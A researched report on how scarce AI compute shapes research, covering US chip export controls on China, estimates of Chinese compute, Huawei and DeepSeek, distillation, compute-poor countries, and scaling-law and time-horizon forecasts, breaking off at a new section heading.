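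Academics still study AI safety. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, the six universities contributed to 795 papers on safety and reliability, and the five companies to 383. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for this work than any of the universities. The companies' most influential papers were on alignment (making models behave as intended) and testing, mostly before release, while academics had more influence on ethics and bias.

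More GPUs would help outsiders train comparison models and study open models in depth, but wouldn't give them access to a closed model's internal workings or to records of how people use it. Strauss and colleagues consider the lack of usage records a major obstacle to research on harms after release, and propose that companies share usage logs and incident reports with approved researchers under privacy protections. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend public compute for safety research, controlled access to companies' models, and independent audits.

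## Comparisons between countries: China under export controls and countries with little compute

Since 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China. China has plenty of engineers and spare electricity, so the effects of a lack of chips are easier to see there than elsewhere. But the controls are an imperfect natural experiment in how researchers respond to scarce compute, because Chinese companies stockpiled parts before new rules took effect, rented chips abroad, bought smuggled ones and turned to Huawei for substitutes.

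Chinese labs also have less money to spend. Goldman Sachs projected that the US hyperscalers would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026, against $102 billion for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance (Heffernan, 2026, *United States vs China*). Chinese labs would therefore probably have less compute even without the controls. But the controls also hold spending down. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it would spend less than planned that year because of the limited supply of AI chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

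### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the first broad controls on October 7, 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022). A chip needed a license if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data links on one of its chips and sold that version in China as the H800.

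In October 2023 BIS dropped its link-speed test and began testing performance density, which is computing speed relative to chip area (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*). That ended sales of the H800, and Nvidia designed a much slower chip, the H20. The 2023 rules also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, as BIS confirmed in May 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

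The AI Diffusion Rule of January 13, 2025 would have extended licensing worldwide and added controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies had until May 15 to comply. On May 13, the new administration told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS did not formally withdraw it until November 2026.

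In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for the H20 too. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is about $82,000 per H100e, more than five times what buyers of Blackwell chips were paying. This comparison overstates how much extra Chinese buyers paid for useful computing power, because the H20 has fast memory and is much better at running models for users than its arithmetic speed suggests. The US government lifted the restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports itself, so some of the scarcity since then has been China's choice. Since January 2026 BIS has reviewed applications to sell China the faster H200 case by case. The conditions include sufficient supply in the United States and testing by an American third party (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

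All these rules covered shipments of chips and left unclear whether renting them was allowed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had even advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips, and data centers there rented them to Chinese companies.

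The rule of November 19, 2026 requires a license for chips going to a foreign data center that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance." One chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the limit is

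12,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) = 758 H100s

Suppliers have to find out who a data center's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Data centers that already exceed the limit have until February 17, 2027, to get permission. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already banned such rentals. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts that this will surprise many companies in the region.

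The rule may be weaker than it looks. It exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a single short-video company, probably ByteDance. A data center can't easily prove that a customer uses its chips only to rank videos. ChinaTalk also reads the rule as excluding data centers inside the United States.

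### How much compute China has

Estimates of China's compute differ mainly because they count different things:

| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | chips that Chinese companies own, excluding smuggled chips | just over 5 percent of the world's compute |
| Epoch AI, since 2022 | chips that ended up in China, including Chinese-made ones | about 10 percent (United States: 72 percent) |
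| ChinaTalk, spring 2026 | chips in China, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad | 2.8 million H100e |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | the same | 4.6 million H100e |

The 10 percent figure comes from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and counts chips by location, regardless of owner. Smuggling could explain much of the difference from the 5 percent figure. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates. One starts with the nearly 300,000 H100e covered by indictments and press investigations, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by each one's likely sales. The range is wide because nobody knows whether investigators have found a tenth of the trade or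 most of it. Trade statistics also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

ChinaTalk estimated China's compute at 2.8 million H100e in two ways. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source of chips, and a companion article works back from how much AI people in China use. The agreement between them gives only limited support to the total, because the companion article's result depends heavily on one assumption. It finds that the country's workloads need about 558,000 H100e, then multiplies that by five on the assumption that only 20 percent of all chips are working at a given moment. If the true share were 10 percent, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it would be 1.9 million.

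Rented chips make up roughly a fifth of China's compute in both of the latest estimates. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of the Institute for Progress study, gives a figure of about 1 million H100 equivalents for 2026. ChinaTalk's newer model puts the figure at 1.2 million. In that model, rented chips make up a third of the compute China could use to train the most advanced models, because the rented clusters are large.

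Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 81,000 H100 equivalents in August 2026, or 7 percent of the capacity of the largest US site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Epoch AI measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat it could remove, and inferred the power supply from that. Spinning fans appeared as colored smears in the images, which showed which buildings were running. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI checked the power estimate against the site's substation and backup generators. The number of chips is less certain, because it depends on estimates of what Huawei had sold by August 2026.

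Horinger's computing equipment draws about 170 megawatts, or 2,100 watts per H100 equivalent, compared with about 830 for Blackwell chips. A Chinese data center with the same power supply as an American one would therefore have about 40 percent as much compute. China has enough electricity to make up for this, but it would also need more chips.

### Huawei's limits

Huawei shipped about 507,000 Ascend AI chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. The average Ascend is also far slower than the average Nvidia chip, so Huawei's expected 2026 output is equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's is equivalent to 23 million, about 26 times as much.

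The Chinese chipmaker SMIC manufactures most of Huawei's processors. US and allied controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. More of its chips also have defects. As an approximation,

share of good dies = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

Huawei's 2025 chip, the 910C, used two dies of about 6.65 square centimeters each, while the new Ascend 950 uses dies of about 4 square centimeters. With a hypothetical 0.2 defects per square centimeter, 26 percent of the 910C's dies would work, compared with 45 percent of the 950's. Smaller dies waste less of each wafer but leave less room for circuits, and the 950 has only half the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022.

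Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. China's own HBM producers are just starting up, so only about 240,000 of that year's 1.5 million Ascend chips will use Chinese HBM. Half of the 1.5 million will use a slower kind of memory found in phones. Huawei sells those chips for processing users' inputs, which takes mostly arithmetic, and keeps its HBM for chips used to generate the answers.

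With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's output in 2028 would be around 1 percent of Nvidia's measured by arithmetic performance and 3 percent measured by memory bandwidth. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it got at home, its output would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's by the first measure.

Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. It plans systems of 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. In such a large system, distant chips have to share connections, so performance depends heavily on how well software divides the work. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

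Running a finished model on Huawei's chips is easier than training one. DeepSeek tuned its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips, and demand pushed up the price of one version of the chip by about 20 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the HBM version in Inner Mongolia and doesn't currently intend to train on them. That is half of the chips of this type that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but equal to only about 80,000 H100e. Other companies may have got further with training. Meituan says that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

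### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a month later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, largely because DeepSeek had put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions. DeepSeek's technical report describes how the company kept the cost down.

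The largest saving came from using only part of the model for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, most of them in separate blocks called experts. A small routing network picks eight experts for each token in each of these layers, so a token passes through only 37 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

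A model that used all its parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as much compute. It would probably also have performed better, so the saving at equal quality is smaller.

DeepSeek also compressed the data its model stores about earlier text. As a model writes, it keeps a set of numbers for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer and reconstructs what it needs from them, while a standard design with the same dimensions would store 32,768. A chip can then hold many more conversations in memory, which makes the model much cheaper to run.

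V3 uses 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones for most of the heavy multiplication. This speeds up the arithmetic but adds rounding errors, which can ruin a long training run. DeepSeek limited these errors by scaling small blocks of numbers separately and adding up the results at higher precision.

DeepSeek's published cost for V3, $5.58 million, is 2.788 million H800-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The run would take about 57 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 chips. The figure leaves out earlier research and test runs, as the report states, as well as salaries and the purchase of the cluster. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs, so V3's full cost was probably several times higher. The published figure is fair for the final run, but it isn't comparable to an American company's whole research budget.

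### Slow service and late models

Although DeepSeek trained V3 on few chips, serving a popular model takes many. In July 2025, a few days after Moonshot released Kimi K2, the company admitted in a post that the model was "SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW." DeepSeek reportedly delayed a launch to avoid the same problem, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Mint also sees the shortage as one reason Chinese labs give away their models, since companies with more chips can then serve the users that the labs can't.

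Chinese labs relied heavily on chips outside China for training. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese labs, which could only have rented or smuggled the chips, according to ChinaTalk. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to install 1.12 million H200s in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, about as much compute as China rents in total, but BIS returned the applications without a decision. Oracle canceled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November 2026, after US officials raised concerns.

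Moonshot depends on foreign data centers more than most. According to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, it has released a major model about every six months and expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centers. The source said capacity available in China could not fill the gap. Moonshot has been looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on theirs. Zhipu, also called Z.AI, missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. In the meantime it released GLM-5.4, which is a quarter of that size but, according to Zhipu, performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. These companies have a motive to exaggerate the harm while BIS is deciding on licenses, though Moonshot is unlikely to want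 customers to think its next model will be late.

### Efficiency, shared progress or distillation?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025 and later four to seven months for the best open Chinese models, NDTV reports. These are short delays for labs with so little compute. Scarcity may have forced Chinese labs to become unusually efficient, or labs everywhere may have been making similar gains while scarcity delayed the Chinese ones.

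A simple calculation helps to separate the two. Suppose that better methods spread to all labs immediately, so that a follower lags only because it has less compute. Then

months behind = 12 × ln(*r*) ÷ ln(*c* × *a*)

where *r* is the leader's advantage in compute, *c* the yearly growth in training compute, and *a* the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a given result each year. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China. If training compute grows 5-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, China should be about 12 months behind. The institute's estimate of the actual gap is 6.5 months. To be that close, Chinese labs would have to get nearly four times as much as American labs out of each unit of compute.

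Efficiency gains made in China could supply some of that factor. At least one of V3's clearly came from the controls. The H800 has slow links, so DeepSeek sent each token to experts on no more than four servers and wrote its own code to hide the delays. But V3 also saved compute in ways that didn't depend on the controls. Google researchers had built language models out of experts in 2017, and anyone with an H100 could use 8-bit arithmetic. Efficiency gains narrow the gap for long only if competitors can't copy them, and DeepSeek published its methods, so an American lab with 16 times the chips can use them too.

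Reproducing an advance also takes less compute than making it first, because knowing that an approach works saves a lab many failed experiments. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several labs built their own within months, some with several times less training compute, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI doubts that such effects are large enough to close a big gap in compute.

Distillation is a rival explanation. A developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI among those responsible. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance and credits changes to the model's architecture. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress calculated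 that China would be 13 months behind without distillation, and that distillation closes about half of that gap. But extra efficiency or uncounted chips would also shorten the gap, so the calculation can't show that distillation was responsible. If the American advantage were 8-fold, for example, the formula would give a gap of only nine months.

At a hypothetical 1,000 tokens each, 200 million distillation exchanges would contain 200 billion tokens, little more than 1 percent of what DeepSeek used to train V3. That is far too little to build a model's basic abilities, but a great deal for refining them afterward. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, similarly says that blocking distillation hurts updates to existing models first, while losing rented chips hurts the large training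 runs behind new ones. In written testimony to a House committee, Chan said that distillation doesn't fully explain the Chinese labs' progress and pointed to their published research. Anthropic itself credits the labs' talent as well as distillation and loopholes in the controls, but it competes with them and favors tighter controls, so it has an interest in how people explain their progress.

Any slowdown in Chinese AI from now on will have two possible causes, which will make it hard to tell how much distillation matters. American labs had strengthened their defenses against distillation by late 2026, and the rental rule arrived in the same weeks. One source told Reuters that the defenses were part of the reason for GLM-5.5's delay. In November, Anthropic's best public model scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' index of model capability, and the best Chinese model scored 47. Tom's Hardware's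 *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months.

On balance, the evidence suggests that scarcity delayed China. It also pushed Chinese labs to use compute somewhat more efficiently, but they have never caught up, and they still seek Nvidia chips whenever they can get them. ChinaTalk's model provides a rough estimate of how much time renting has saved. By the end of 2028, China would reach a given level of compute a little more than a month later for every tenth of its rented compute that the new rule actually removes. The delay to its AI models would probably be shorter, since Chinese labs can still learn from others' work.

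### Countries with almost no accelerators

The United States and China together have about 82 percent of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count of where chips have gone. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, at the University of Oxford, checked the websites of nine cloud companies (three American, three Chinese and three European) in late 2024 to map where people can rent AI compute. The companies offered AI chips at locations in only 32 countries. American companies ran 87 of these locations, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six.

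In an earlier, 2024 version of the map, the same researchers also grouped countries by type of chip. They called countries with chips suited to training models the "Compute North," countries with chips mainly useful for running them the "Compute South," and countries with none "Compute Deserts." Most of Africa and much of Latin America fell into the last group.

The method counts a location with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand, so chips are distributed even more unevenly than the map shows. It also leaves out neoclouds, university clusters and companies' private data centers, so a "desert" may have some accelerators.

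A developer in a country with little compute can still rent chips abroad. In June 2025 The New York Times described a Kenyan startup, Qhala, whose staff did much of their work early in the morning, when Americans were asleep and connections were faster. Renting four H100s for a month at $2 an hour each costs about $5,800 in both Nairobi and San Francisco, but few Kenyan startups can raise money as easily as Californian ones. The problem is unequal access rather than a shortage. Free open models, many of them Chinese, reduce how much compute developers need.

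Having data centers nearby doesn't guarantee access either. Malaysia hosts many AI chips, but three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Under the November 2026 rule, exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month, so an American cloud company can now equip a data center in Johor more easily than a Malaysian company can.

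## Models and forecasts: what scarcity implies for AI progress

The estimate of how far the chip shortage set China back treated compute and better methods as separate sources of progress. In practice they are hard to separate, because labs also need compute to find better methods. Forecasts of how scarcity affects progress therefore depend on how well researchers, or AI systems that do research, can make up for missing chips.

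### How compute turns into progress

With more compute, a lab can train a larger model on more data, and its researchers can test more ideas before they commit to a design. The finished model can also reason for longer before it answers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models brought the same gain as a tenfold increase in training compute, though each answer then costs much more to produce.

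Labs also use compute to earn the revenue that funds more compute. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in early 2026, and Epoch AI cites reports that the company was doubling its compute spending, from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. A lab that has to turn customers away because it is short of compute loses some of this revenue.

Extra compute for one use doesn't necessarily make up for a shortage in another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models a lab whose AI systems help improve their successors. The lab needs inference compute to run its AI researchers, experiment compute to test their ideas and training compute to build the next model, and any of these can become the bottleneck. Human labor can also become the bottleneck if AI can do only part of the research.

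### What a scaling law implies

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a model's error to the compute used to train it:

loss = *E* + *a* × *C*^(−*b*)

The loss measures how badly the model predicts text. *C* is training compute, *E* is the loss that no amount of training can remove, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the method and the data. For small models of the current type, Gundlach and colleagues assumed *E* was 1.9 and found that *b* was 0.093. Other studies they cite found values of *b* between 0.092 and 0.154.

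Because *b* is so small, every improvement requires multiplying compute. With *b* = 0.093, ten times as much compute cuts the removable part of the loss by 19 percent, and halving that part takes about 1,700 times as much. With *b* = 0.154, halving it takes only 90 times as much, so forecasts are very sensitive to the value of *b*.

If compute grows *g*-fold a year, multiplying it by *M* takes ln(*M*) ÷ ln(*g*) years. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, the 1,700-fold increase takes 4.6 years. If the logarithm of compute grew half as fast, compute would grow √5-fold, or 2.24-fold, a year. Models would keep improving, but each further step would take twice as long. The 1,700-fold increase would take 9.3 years, and the removable loss would fall by 7 percent a year instead of 14.

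The formula holds the method fixed, though, and labs keep finding better ones. Loss is also a poor guide to what people can do with a model, since a small drop in loss can bring a large gain in usefulness.

### A 2024 forecast of the limits

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI asked whether training runs could keep growing 4-fold a year. That growth would lead to runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, 5,000 times as large as the one for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow:

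| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, many sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The power estimate starts from the 16,000 H100s that trained Llama, which needed about 27 megawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. A run 5,000 times as large would need 27 × 5,000 ÷ 24, or roughly 6,000 megawatts.

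Latency, the time signals take to travel between chips, limits how much useful training a lab can fit into a year, however many chips it has. Training proceeds in steps, and each step needs the result of the one before. A lab can process more text per step, but beyond some point the extra text teaches the model little.

Epoch AI concluded that 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible, and expected power to become the limit first, followed by chips.

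So far the trend has held up. The largest known run, for Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the largest runs grew 4-fold a year after that, they would reach 2 × 10²⁹ in 4.3 years, or late 2029. Developers now publish so little about their training runs that it is hard to tell whether they are still keeping this pace. The computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and one site in Indiana already has about 1.1 gigawatts of power.

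Chip production grew faster than planned, but chips were still scarce. TSMC's 2024 plans implied packaging capacity of about 87,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, and later estimates for that year are 106,000 to 140,000. Epoch AI thought a wafer shortage was unlikely to limit production, and AI 2027, published in April 2025, called this very unlikely for the next three years. By late 2025, TSMC described its wafer capacity as very tight. Both forecasts underestimated demand more than they overestimated supply.

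The forecast also assumed that a lab could use up to 80 percent of its compute for training, but OpenAI needed most of its chips to serve users and run experiments. Labs therefore ran short of compute for their work as a whole long before they reached the limits on a single training run.

Later forecasts disagree about when growth will slow. In 2025 Epoch AI argued that it would slow because larger clusters take longer to build. xAI built its first 100,000-chip cluster in 122 days, but most projects of that size take one to two years, and Meta's Hyperion site will have taken four or five years. Companies therefore wait longer each time if they order the next data center only after seeing what one generation of models can earn. The records for single sites show no such slowdown yet.

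Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* still concludes that growth through 2030 is feasible. It lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown. The online essay *Slowdown After 2028* projects that training compute will grow only a quarter to a third as fast as before after 2027 to 2029. The amount of progress made in the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would then take 20 to 25 years.

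### How long two labs can outgrow the world

OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole, which they can do only while other users hold a large share. Epoch AI illustrates this with two labs that start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year. If the world's compute grows *g*-fold a year, then

share after *t* years = 20 percent × (4 ÷ *g*)^*t*

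and the share reaches 100 percent after ln(5) ÷ ln(4 ÷ *g*) years. With *g* = 3, that takes 5.6 years. With *g* = 2.5, it takes 3.4 years. Counting from the end of 2025, the labs would have all the world's AI compute by the summer of 2031 in the slower case and by mid-2029 in the faster one.

The faster case is probably more accurate, since sales of new compute have been growing about 2.5-fold a year by Epoch AI's count.

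The labs would run into trouble well before either date, because they would need a rapidly growing share of new chips:

| Year | Share of all compute, world growing 3-fold | Share of that year's new compute | Share of all compute, world growing 2.5-fold | Share of that year's new compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 27% | 30% | 32% | 40% |
| 2027 | 36% | 40% | 51% | 64% |
| 2028 | 47% | 53% | 82% | 102% |
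| 2029 | 63% | 71% | | |
| 2030 | 84% | 95% | | |

If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the two labs would need more than all the new chips in 2028. They could also rent older chips from other companies, as Anthropic did from SpaceX, but for each further deal they would have to outbid users with a more valuable use for the chips.

The labs could keep growing 4-fold a year only if the whole industry did. Epoch AI calculates that this would require capital spending to more than double every year, even though chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance. Spending was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Even if it only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers such growth possible only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

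OpenAI's plans already suggest some slowing. It expects data center capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year from 2025, down from 3-fold. Once the two labs can't increase their share of the world's compute, their compute will grow only as fast as the world's. A tenfold increase takes 2.5 years at 2.5-fold annual growth, compared with 1.7 years at 4-fold.

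### Can research effort replace compute?

A lab that can't get more chips could hire more researchers, or use AI agents as researchers, to choose experiments more carefully. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes. If it is below 1, they are complements, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

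The difference is large when one input grows much more than the other. Suppose compute and labor matter equally at first, and a lab's research labor then grows 100-fold while its compute stays the same. Its effective research effort rises about 35-fold if σ = 2.58, doesn't quite double if σ = 0.5, and doesn't rise at all if σ = 0.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from company accounts and job postings, and training compute and chip rents from Epoch AI. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If the two are good substitutes, labs should have shifted strongly toward compute. The basic equation is

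ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, labs use about six times as much research compute per employee.

But an experiment that was large in 2016 is tiny today, so Whitfill and Wu tried another version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the latest models. This version adds the term (1 − σ) × ln(training compute) to the equation. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies that extra researchers add nothing without more large experiments.

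Neither result is firm. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, training compute appears on both sides of the second equation and largely cancels out, so the near-zero estimate mostly reflects how headcounts changed. Epoch AI's estimates for the same year suggest OpenAI used far more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did.

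Labs' experience in 2026 suggests that coding agents can substitute for some compute. In a survey for OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher said they would give up 30 percent of their team's compute to keep coding agents for three months. But the agents also run on compute. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of them a day at list prices, enough to rent about 40 H100s around the clock at the contract rates of March 2026. The survey asked about a moderate trade, so its results can't be used to predict what would happen if a lab had 100 times as many agents and no more chips for experiments.

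### Gains that appear only at large scale

If methods that work in small experiments worked equally well in large ones, researchers would need little compute. Gundlach and colleagues tested whether they do, using innovations made between 2012 and 2023. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times as efficient over that period.

The researchers defined the gain from a new method as a function of compute, *f*(*C*). A lab that uses the new method needs only *C* ÷ *f*(*C*) to match what the old method achieves with *C*. To measure this gain, they trained small language models with up to 29 million parameters, removed innovations one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most innovations saved less than half of the compute. Together, the tested innovations gave a gain of 7.9, although multiplying their separate gains would have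 given 21.7. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, such as better data, the total stayed below 100.

Then they compared models of different sizes. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM after 2017. At a high loss, which takes little compute to reach, the Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold. At a lower loss it was 29-fold. This is what scaling laws predict if the new method has a larger exponent than the old one:

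*f*(*C*) grows in proportion to *C*^(1 − *b*(old) ÷ *b*(new))

The two measurements imply that the advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolating to a typical notable training run of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the switch to Transformers. A better balance between model size and data contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,400. The two scale-dependent changes, the switch to Transformers and the better balance, account for 88 percent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

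If this is right, scarcity slows progress because a lab with less compute trains smaller models and also gains less from the same published methods. Its researchers may reject a good idea because it looks unimpressive in a small test. Past efficiency gains would be a poor guide to what labs could achieve if their compute stopped growing.

However, the extrapolation covers a huge range, from experiments that start at about 10¹⁶ operations to a run of 1.3 × 10²². A small error in the LSTM's exponent would change the result a lot. Researchers have also spent far less effort on making LSTMs scale well. The experiments also exclude reinforcement learning, which has become much more important since 2023.

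### Time horizons under slower compute growth

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if compute grew more slowly.

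Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends on training compute *C* multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, *A*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

In the second, algorithms improve at a speed that depends on experiment compute, *E*:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Since β is positive, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. When experiment compute grows steadily, algorithms end up growing at λ ÷ β times its growth rate. If *F* is also a power law, and training and experiment compute grow together, then

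growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute would thus turn a seven-month doubling time into fourteen months.

Whitfill and colleagues checked their model against the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, the language models use the same methods but different amounts of compute. The model predicts a straight line between the logarithms of compute and time horizon, with the same slope in both families. Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 91 percent of the variation, or 95 percent after a correction for how the language models balanced size and training data. But most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

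The forecast combines estimates of OpenAI's research and training compute from 2018 to 2025, based on its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with the company's own spending projections through 2030. In these projections, growth slows around 2028. OpenAI's models would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach an 80 percent success rate on such tasks seven years later than the old trend suggests. The delays are greater for longer tasks and higher success rates because models would reach the easier milestones before the slowdown. If the flattening at the top is real, even week-long tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

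The forecast assumes that only compute limits algorithmic progress. Allowing for human researchers changes little, since halving compute growth would still reduce horizon growth by about 45 percent. But the model rules out AI researchers speeding up progress without more compute, which Whitfill and Wu's basic estimate would allow.

### Why progress quickened during a shortage

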